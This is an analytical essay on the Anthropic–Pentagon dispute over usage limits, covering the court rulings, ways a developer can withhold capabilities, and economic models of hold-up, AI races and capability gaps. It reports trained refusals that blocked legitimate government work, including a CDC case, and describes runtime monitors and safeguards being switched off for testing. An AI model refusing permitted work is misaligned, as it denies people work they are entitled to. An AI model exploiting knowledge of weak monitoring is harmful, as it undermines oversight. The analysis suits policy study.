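# Whether frontier AI developers can withhold capabilities from national-security customers without ceding advantage to rivals

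## What is withheld, from whom, and who the rivals are

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and military and intelligence agencies are among the buyers. Some of these companies refuse to allow the agencies certain uses, or withhold certain capabilities from them.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) on condition that nobody used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and strikes it without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded an any-lawful-use clause instead, which would let the government use the models for any purpose the law allows, whatever the developer's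 own rules. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The case raises the questions of whether a company can keep such restrictions for long and whether doing so weakens the United States against its rivals.

Much of what outsiders know about the arrangement comes from the lawsuits that followed when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national-security systems, and it lets the government exclude the supplier from them. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts and ruled for Anthropic. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against the company under a different statute. That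 second case is still open. In November the administration urged the full court not to rehear it, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

### Why the limits fall on uses

The maker of a general-purpose model cannot decline to build a military capability the way an arms maker can decline to build a missile, because the model is dual-use, meaning that the same skill serves civilian and military ends. In one scenario that the D.C. Circuit majority drew from the record, Claude classifies an object as a military target, determines that it meets the criteria for an attack, and launches a strike. This involves recognising an object, checking it against a rule and sending a command to a connected system, much as software does when it sorts parcels at a customs depot.

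Surveillance also relies on skills that have ordinary uses. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out that the government can, without a warrant, buy data on ordinary Americans from brokers and have an AI combine it into a profile of each person. A hospital needs the same skill to match up its patients' scattered files.

The developer therefore has to restrict use by purpose, which is often not clear from a single prompt. Some tasks are specific enough to block outright, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, which Anthropic has disabled in Claude. Most military work is less specific, and Anthropic did not try to keep the Pentagon from using Claude for most of it. By January 2026, its terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

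### Five ways of withholding, and who can enforce them

Withholding is any act by a developer that denies a national-security customer a use or a capability. The customer may be an agency or a contractor working for one. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security users, reached the Pentagon through partner companies' platforms, and those partners agreed to Anthropic's terms. Developers can withhold in five ways, and the most important consideration is how well each still works once the model runs on a classified network.

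The bluntest way to withhold a model is to refuse to sell it. A company can enforce that refusal alone before delivery, but it has less power afterward. The district court in California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends with providing the model, and that the company cannot then access, alter or shut down the copy. A company that stops selling therefore denies the customer the next model but leaves the present one running. The customer is still left with an aging model, because a Claude model cannot be updated like ordinary software and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. Refusing to sell does not work for a company that has already released an open-weight model, because anyone can use the published parameters to run and modify it.

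A usage policy is the contract terms that restrict what a customer may do with the model. Both of Anthropic's contested limits took this form, and Judge Lin described the policy as a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the prompts that Pentagon users entered. On a classified network, then, compliance is left to the customer, and the developer would learn of a breach only if somebody told it. Such a policy still has some value, since the Pentagon would probably not have spent months trying to remove a term it meant to ignore.

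The usage policy relies on the customer to keep a promise. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, described a more intrusive arrangement. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for any exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a say in operations beyond the usage policy itself.

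A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. It is stored in the model's parameters, so it still works on a classified network with nobody enforcing it. This troubled the D.C. Circuit majority, who wrote that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, and the judges found that fear reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

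The California record documents a much milder incident. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The case shows that refusals are a blunt way to withhold capabilities, because they also blocked people with a legitimate reason to ask.

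Whether a buyer can find such refusals beforehand is disputed. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work before the department approves it. Government lawyers answered that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, Fortune (2026) reported. Judge Rao of the appeals court called the model a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing should find frequent refusals but cannot rule out rare ones. This limit applies to every supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other.

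The buyer also can't easily train a refusal away. The Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's engineers to adapt the model for military use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The developer's influence therefore lies in what it trains into each model before delivery. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the appeals court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates.

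Runtime safeguards are separate software that monitors a model in use and can flag or block requests. On the commercial Claude, they detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a limited monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The difference comes from who hosts the model. A developer that ran the model on its own servers and sold only access could monitor every request and cut off service, which is presumably why a military would hesitate to buy on those terms for secret work.

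Under tiered access, a developer gives a capability only to users it has approved. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and it later extended access to government partners. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. The government thus had access to Mythos while its lawyers defended the designation of Anthropic in court, an awkwardness that Axios pointed out in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A developer can easily enforce a tier when granting access, but once an approved user holds a copy on a closed network, the developer must rely on the contract and on whatever it trained into the model.

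The Pentagon wanted to remove two limits that Anthropic could not enforce. It won in the appeals court partly because of trained refusals, although these are separate from the contract terms in dispute.

### Three losses

People on both sides speak of harm to national security, and they can mean quite different things by it.

A state may want to use a model for a job that the developer will not allow. There is little American evidence even of this. The D.C. Circuit majority cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation. In what appears to be the same episode, the California court found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. The government did not identify any step the company took to stop the use, and Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to it.

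Losing the best supplier is a bigger loss, because the state also loses the uses nobody objected to. The size of the loss depends on the substitute, meaning the best model the state can use instead, and on the capability gap, meaning how far the substitute lags behind in test scores or months. In Anthropic's case, the state caused much of this loss itself. The company was willing to keep selling under its two limits, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, excluded the company after telling it that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

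Strategic advantage is a state's military or intelligence lead over a rival state. Withholding a model shrinks that lead only if the capability matters in the field, the substitute is clearly worse, and the rival puts something comparable to use. Adoption, meaning an organisation's actual use of a model rather than its access to one, can outweigh these factors. In a hypothetical case where the substitute trails by four months but an army needs two years to build any model into its routines, the gap would make little difference.

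Anthropic feared that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. The prospect of such a loss gives a company a strong reason to yield, but a loss to the firm doesn't show whether the United States has fallen behind another country.

### Rival firms and rival states

Rival firms compete to supply the same state, so one can supply what another withholds. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from". According to The Decoder, an official told Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed by mid-February 2026 to drop their guardrails for ordinary users in their Pentagon work. One of the three had also accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. The official was speaking during a negotiation and had reason to make Anthropic look isolated. But some customers did switch, including an Anthropic partner that moved to a competitor's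 model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

If a developer refuses to supply a capability, the state can turn to a rival firm that is willing to. The state then loses little, but a developer that wanted to prevent a use mostly fails, because the use goes ahead on someone else's model. The worse the available substitutes, the more a refusal prevents and the more it weakens the state, so both effects are greatest where no good substitute exists.

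A rival state can gain when a developer withholds a capability from its own government, and a government that can order its companies to supply it may not face the same refusals. American officials usually have China in mind. In October 2026, 17 former senior officials warned that the appeals ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI while the United States competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They cited Mythos as an example of what the Pentagon could lose. The officials were supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, and they warned about the danger of excluding a supplier, whereas the Pentagon sees the danger in the limits the supplier imposes.

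### Who should decide

The government's case starts with the claim that decisions about war belong to people whom voters can remove. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority does not belong to "a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), an advocacy group that filed a brief for the government, makes the argument most carefully. He grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders also have a practical need to plan around their tools, which they cannot do if a supplier may reopen the terms once an operation is under way.

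Anthropic's case rests partly on safety and partly on democracy. Amodei told the Pentagon that lethal autonomous warfare was beyond what Claude could currently do reliably, and he presented the limits as based on knowledge of how the models fail. He also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law is not enough. Better models would remove the objection about reliability but make the surveillance more powerful. A government could also accept the reliability argument as engineering advice while rejecting the surveillance argument as political.

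Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to sell, and Judge Lin held that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor. The two sides disagree about selling with conditions attached. The charge that Anthropic sought a veto by setting conditions is weaker than it sounds, because a buyer with many other vendors can go elsewhere. The charge is strongest when the military already depends on a model and cannot replace it in time.

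## What theories of competition predict

A supplier's conditions can block a military use only when the military cannot do the same job with another model. Theories of competition differ on how often that happens and what a state should do about it. Economists devised some of these theories for other markets, and those written for AI mostly concern the pace of research, so applying them to limits on military use requires extra inferences, which weaken some of the predictions.

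### When another firm will sell

According to the substitution argument, a customer refused by one developer will buy from another and use AI for the same purpose. The argument depends on another firm being willing to sell, its model doing the job about as well, and the customer being able to switch without much trouble.

Suppose, for illustration, that all military uses of the best model are worth 100 a year to a state, that the developer forbids uses worth 2 of that 100, and that the best substitute is 5% worse at everything. If the state accepts the limit and forgoes the forbidden uses, it loses 2. If it expels the developer and runs everything on the substitute, it loses 5% of 100, or 5. If it keeps the developer for the permitted work and uses the substitute only for the forbidden work, it loses 5% of 2, or 0.1.

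On these numbers the state should accept the limit and buy a second model, because it would lose fifty times as much by expelling the developer. But 1.9 of the 2 points of forbidden use go ahead anyway. A limit held by one firm does the state little harm because it prevents little of the use it forbids, so the developer cannot consistently tell the public that its limit stops surveillance while telling the Pentagon that the limit does no harm.

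Both parts of this result depend on the capability gap. If the substitute were 50% worse, the state would lose 1 by using the workaround and 50 by expelling the supplier. The limit would then prevent half of what it was meant to prevent, and the state would have more reason to resent the supplier but be far less able to do without it.

The substitution argument's main weakness is that it treats other firms' willingness to sell as fixed. A public refusal might embarrass competitors into adopting the same limit, or it might alert them to a contract they could win. The argument also ignores that a refusal can delay a use even if it doesn't prevent it. And it doesn't apply to a developer that only wants to avoid taking part in a use, because that developer succeeds whether or not others sell. The argument would be weaker if competitors copied the limit, or if a forbidden use stayed undone for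 a long time while they were free to support it.

### The fear of losing a supplier

In the example, the state keeps doing business with a firm that has refused it some uses. A military planner might object that the firm could refuse other uses later, perhaps during a war. Economists call this problem hold-up, and Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) gave a standard account of it in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*.

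Hold-up can arise when one party invests in something that is worth much more with one partner than with any other, because no contract can cover every future event. An army, for example, might train its analysts on a particular model, write software around it and get it approved for classified networks. The amount at risk is the difference between the investment's value with the present partner and its value with the next best one, because the present partner can demand a share of that difference by threatening to leave. Oliver Williamson, who developed much of the economics of such contracts, stressed that a market with many bidders can turn into a bargain between two parties once they have invested in each other.

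Klein (1988) restated the idea in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* and returned to the relationship between General Motors and Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies. A buyer can remove the risk that a supplier will cancel by owning the supplier, or it can protect itself with a contract that a court will enforce. For a military that buys AI, ownership would mean building its own frontier model.

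The theory predicts that a buyer will fight a limit much harder than the forbidden uses alone would justify, because the limit is evidence that the supplier is prepared to refuse. If the supplier in the example also has a probability *p* of withdrawing in a crisis during the year, at a cost of 40 to the state, the expected cost of keeping it rises to 0.1 + 40*p*, while expelling it still costs 5. Expulsion is the better choice only if *p* exceeds (5 − 0.1)/40, or 12.25%, so the state would have to expect such a withdrawal about once every eight years.

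That threshold is probably too low because it assumes that the replacement supplier never withdraws. If the replacement has a chance *q* of withdrawing at the same cost, *p* must exceed *q* by 12.25 percentage points. The cost of 40 also assumes that the state has no backup ready. A state that already runs the substitute for the forbidden uses has a partly tested backup. If this reduced the crisis cost to 10, expulsion would be worthwhile only if *p* exceeded 49%.

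A smaller capability gap lowers the threshold. With a substitute only 1% worse, it falls to 2.45%, and a nervous planner could easily justify expulsion. But if the substitute is nearly as good, the loss from a withdrawal should be far below 40, unless switching takes a long time. The case for expulsion on grounds of hold-up therefore depends on an unusual combination, in which the state can switch with little disruption in peacetime but only with great disruption in a crisis. Such cases may exist, because a planned change of supplier over six months is quite different from an unplanned one over a weekend.

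In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They list ways a supplier can shape military decisions without formal authority. The supplier can write restrictions into the model or the contract, change the model's behaviour through an update, or threaten to suspend or reprice the service. It may also be the only party that knows why the model refused a request. Wei and Shu add that procurement staff may, over time, come to expect only what the dominant supplier offers.

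The paper's remedy is to make the model replaceable. The state would own the software that assigns tasks to models, applies the rules, keeps the logs and requires a person's approval before any action. Commercial models would connect to it through a common format. For each system, the paper proposes asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. It reports no experiment, so it does not show how much performance a military would lose by treating models as interchangeable. Still, the proposal fits the economics well. Replaceability makes the investment less specialised to begin with, rather than protecting a specialised investment as ownership and contracts do, and so lowers the 40 in the worked example.

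There is some evidence that the Pentagon did depend on Claude. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that Claude kept processing targets through Palantir's Maven intelligence platform even after the government banned the model, because the military had built it too deeply into its classified systems to remove it. This supports the claim about switching costs but complicates the claim about withdrawal, since the copy already on the classified network kept running through a bitter dispute. The state risked suddenly losing the help of the supplier's engineers rather than the model itself.

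Officials are also developing procurement rules that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). These rights would protect the government's use of the copy it already has. They could not by themselves make a company sell its next model, and they would not remove a refusal trained into the current one.

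Hold-up can also come from the buyer, as in Anthropic's case, where the government reopened the terms after both sides had invested. This matters because, as *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) points out, the United States mostly has to attract private companies. It can rarely compel them, apart from occasional use of the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private production. If the government becomes known for changing terms, other firms may ask for more money or put less effort into products that only the government can use.

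Simple versions of the theory leave out this effect on reputation. They also don't distinguish a supplier that threatens to leave unless it is paid more from one that states its limits at the outset. A supplier that publishes its limits might even be more predictable than a competitor that has never considered its own. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless accepted a legal version of the Pentagon's fear. Evidence against that fear would include cases where a supplier kept serving a military through a war despite an open quarrel, or where a military replaced a deeply embedded model within weeks at little cost.

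### Having the best model and using it

Adoption theories contradict the example's assumption that a state gets the full value of whatever model it holds. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. A navy that buys an aircraft carrier still has to train pilots, rewrite doctrine and learn to protect the ship.

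Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He contends that technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity, strengthened the countries that spread them through many industries over decades, and that having the first or best version mattered less than having enough people trained to apply it. "Engines of Power" (2023), which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, applies a comparison between AI and electricity to armed forces.

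If they are right, a limit on a few uses should hardly affect a state's strategic advantage. Expulsion could still do harm, mainly by interrupting what people have learned to do. Suppose the military in the example has so far absorbed only 30 of the 100 points of possible use. If it moves to a substitute that is 5% worse, the state loses 1.5 points a year. But if the move also leaves units without a working model for two months while staff retrain and engineers reconnect the software, the state loses another 5 points, more than three times the annual loss from lower quality. The state may lose nothing by forgoing the forbidden uses if no unit was ready to adopt them.

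Intense security competition can also lead states to deploy a technology too early. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) draws on Geist and Lohn's argument that errors and misunderstandings are most likely just after AI makes a new capability possible. If a developer's limit delayed a use during that period, the state would lose less than the capability's face value, and possibly nothing it would later regret losing.

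Some capabilities require little organisational change, which is a problem for adoption theories. A small team of specialists may be able to use a much better tool for finding software flaws within days of getting it, without any change to the rest of the armed forces. The historical cases also run over decades, so they are a poor guide to a month-long crisis. It would be evidence against these theories if a state gained a clear military edge soon after receiving a better model, without reorganising, or if a state lost ground to a rival because one supplier withheld one model.

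### Races between developers

Race models examine whether a developer can keep its limit without falling behind rivals, whereas the arguments so far take the limit as given and consider what the state loses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a number *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution reduces a team's lead. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

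In this model, every team has the same enmity, *e*, which measures how much it minds a competitor succeeding. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a competitor does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. At *e* = 1, a competitor's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. With *n* teams, the expected loss is *ε*/*n*, from the added danger in cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and *s* cannot exceed 1. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If *e*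 is instead one half, two teams take full precautions and there is no danger.

In this model, better information raises the risk of disaster. With two teams and the same values of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to two thirds once each team knows its own capability. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so the leader takes less care when a competitor is close behind.

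Armstrong and colleagues' race model differs from the case of military limits in two ways. It includes no buyer or state, and it assumes that caution directly slows a team down. Anthropic's ban on two uses did not slow its research. The ban hurt the company through lost sales, which could leave less money for research, and through the government's retaliation. The model therefore predicts pressure on a usage limit only to the extent that the limit damages the developer's competitive position. A developer with a comfortable lead should keep its limits longest and start to drop them as its lead shrinks. A firm that kept a damaging limit for years while competitors drew level would be evidence against the prediction.

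Some experimental evidence supports the part of the theory that matters most here, the role of falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a private risk, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind drove unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk alone could not explain them. People playing a game are a rough stand-in for companies with boards and investors.

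Newer models differ on what happens when one developer holds back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Faster research raises a lab's chance of commercial leadership, but also the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. Racing labs devote 50% of their computing power to this research. If one lab cuts its share almost to zero, the others cut theirs only to 35%, and risk falls by 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

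Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about commitment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the competitors' response depends on how large the prize is relative to what every surviving firm keeps. Near the point where all labs behave alike, competitors slow down if the prize is large enough and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between these two responses.

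Gan's percentages come from a scenario that assumes the 50% share and adjusts the rest of the model to fit it, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The model also concerns restraint in research, where a competitor's slower pace helps everyone. With usage limits, a competitor can directly undo a developer's refusal by taking over the military contract, so substitution is probably a worse problem than Gan's 27% suggests.

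*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can cause firms to deploy too soon, but that firms may also wait to learn from competitors' deployments. This suggests that some limits on military use may be a way of waiting. A company may refuse a use until a competitor has tried it and withstood the publicity, in which case the limit should disappear soon after the competitor succeeds.

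Models of rivalry between states have a similar form. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses becomes less secure if its rival continues. In the worked example, though, one firm's limit takes away only 0.1 of the state's own capability, however much weight the state gives to its rival's.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped research altogether, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first it makes about 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. These figures rest on another group's scenario and are not an estimate of China's position, but they show why halting research is very different from banning two uses, which lets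 the leader's research continue.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A company's limit could help only if foreign governments noticed and believed it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private lab, as an extension of American state power. Observers who see companies that way have little reason to be reassured when one firm refuses to sell to a military that its competitors supply.

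Gan's two papers cover both the race between firms and the race between states, but they model the two separately. The paper on labs leaves out foreign rivals, and the paper on countries treats each country as a single actor. Neither paper covers a developer's dispute with its own government, in which the state is at once the customer, the regulator and a competitor of other states.

### When all the leading firms hold the same limit

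If every leading firm refuses the same uses, the state can't switch to another leading firm and has to use a weaker substitute for that work, such as an older or open-weight model. The table shows the state's annual loss in the illustrative example, assuming the substitute is 60% worse and leaving aside the risk of withdrawal.

| The state's response | One firm refuses | All leading firms refuse |
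|---|---|---|
| Leave the forbidden uses undone | 2 | 2 |
| Keep the supplier and use the best available alternative for the forbidden uses | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Expel the supplier and move to the next best firm | 5 | 6.1 |

The common limit now prevents 60% of the forbidden use by value, up from 5%, and the state's loss is twelve times as large. Expelling a firm gets the state nothing it wanted, because the next firm has the same limit. It also offers little protection against withdrawal if firms with the same limits are about equally likely to walk away. Developers that want their limits to prevent forbidden use therefore have good reason to act together, which the state has good reason to stop.

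The state can most easily break a joint refusal by rewarding the first firm to defect. Restoring a leading model to the forbidden uses is worth only 1.1 to the state, but the state can also offer the defector the permitted work, so the defector could win all of the state's business. Gan similarly finds that a voluntary pledge to slow research does not hold, because each lab gains by speeding up once the others have slowed.

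Self-interest can sometimes sustain restraint between rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If their technology gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Of racing and mutual restraint, only racing is stable when that risk is low, both are stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high.

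The more hopeful predictions in that range do not fit usage limits well, because the harms these limits are meant to prevent would not normally put every AI company out of business. Mass surveillance would mainly harm the people watched, and a mistaken strike would harm the people it hit. Public anger, staff resignations or the loss of foreign customers could give firms a shared reason to refuse, but a firm that expected its competitors to take most of the blame would still be tempted to sell.

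A shared limit also depends on its members noticing when one of them breaks it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the others respond. Military contracts can hide a good deal, especially on classified networks. The customer knows which firms have agreed to what, but its account is not very reliable because it gains by making any holdout feel alone. Imperfect detection could still deter cheating. In Gan's example of an agreement between countries, a 32% chance of catching a secret breach in time is enough to deter it, though a breach attempted anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. The obvious way for firms to punish a defector is also a strange one, because they would be dropping the limit themselves.

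Restraint gets harder as the number of firms grows. In Gan's model of labs, two competitors put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in the maximum of 95%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed. Past a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to welcome a rule that binds everyone, according to the University of Chicago's account.

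Competition law restricts how firms can arrange such a rule themselves. US antitrust law can treat an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott. Companies that adopt the same policy independently face less legal risk, but none can hold the others to it. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting case by case, by their effects, and suggests that safety standards differ from agreements on prices or output. A joint refusal to support certain military uses doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it partly concerns safety but also restricts what a buyer can get.

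Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have already agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September 2026. Gan reports that even this agreement may raise antitrust concerns. The accord covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and it carries no penalties. None of its measures restricts military use, and the White House is unlikely to add one that does, because it objects to such restrictions.

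Open-weight models restrict what a limit shared by every leading firm can achieve, since the state can run them without anyone's permission. If the fallback in the example were 10% worse instead of 60%, the state would lose 0.2 under a shared limit, and the limit would prevent almost nothing. Openness affects the race itself differently. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their findings slow down to the pace of a common rule, because none can get ahead. Real releases, however, are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals. For a developer trying to prevent a particular use, a good open-weight model is another source of supply that can never be withdrawn.

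A law against the use itself would avoid most of these problems. It would bind the military whichever model it ran, including an open-weight one, and no company could win a contract by permitting a use its rivals refused. A contract clause allowing "any lawful use" would no longer cover the banned use.

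## How far the substitutes lag behind the best model

The worked example used made-up substitutes that were 5%, 10% or 60% worse than the best model. Researchers have measured some real capability gaps, though on general tests rather than military work. A gap in months, or lag, is the time between the best models reaching a level of capability and a substitute reaching it.

A state that loses its best supplier can turn first to another American company. If every leading company refuses, it needs an open-weight model, and the strongest of those now come from China. Scores for Chinese models therefore help measure both the quality of the last-resort substitute and the United States' lead over its main rival.

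### Another American company's model

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

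Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress is worth about 2 points. The uncertainty around a single model's score can be larger than that. For OpenAI's o3, the 90% confidence interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5. The index therefore often cannot reliably separate the leader from the runner-up.

But the seven weeks measure how long a model stays on top, and the model that replaces it can come from the same company. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 came straight after its o1-mini, and its o3-pro came straight after o3. A state that excludes a company also loses that company's later models, so it should care more about how the company compares with its competitors over several years. So far the top position has moved among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests that excluding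 any one of them would not leave a state permanently far behind on general ability.

An average can still hide a large gap in one skill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, ran leading American models and a Chinese open-weight model on the same tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table shows some of the scores in per cent.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight) |
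|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in a browser engine | 57.2 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 65.6 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 80.1 | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 92.9 | 95.5 | 91.4 |
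| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

A government that switched from Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5 would have lost very little on most of these tests and might have gained on the hacking puzzles, but its ExploitBench score would have dropped by 29%. Switching to GLM-5.2 would have lowered its score by 63% on ExploitBench and 48% on PortBench. The example's 5% is therefore a fair guess for general work with a rival company's model, and its 60% is plausible for some specialised work with an open-weight model. However, these are percentages of test scores, and the loss might matter much more or much less to a military.

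The bottom rows also show that differences between models can be hidden when a test is saturated, meaning that most strong models score near the maximum. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond and by almost 36 on ExploitBench. A buyer who looked only at scores on science questions and school mathematics would think the two models were interchangeable.

CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals before measuring their capabilities. A customer whose copy still has restrictions could get worse performance than CAISI measured, and for some tasks a weaker model that complies may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

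### Open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by three months on average. In May 2026, it estimated that they had been four months, or 8 points, behind since the start of that year. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The figures of four months and 8 points don't fit together well, since at 14 points a year the best models take about seven months to gain 8 points. Much of the discrepancy may come from how one measures the lag. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January, a new one scores 158 in July, and an open-weight model scoring 154 appears in September. The lag is two months if counted from July, when a closed model first passed 154, but eight if counted from January, when the last closed model below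 154 came out. It is five months if counted from April, when a straight line between the two closed models reaches 154. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers a fitted line because it is symmetric, but concedes that it can hide a real break in the trend.

Governments have done the more detailed testing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, some suitable for a technically minded novice and others for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

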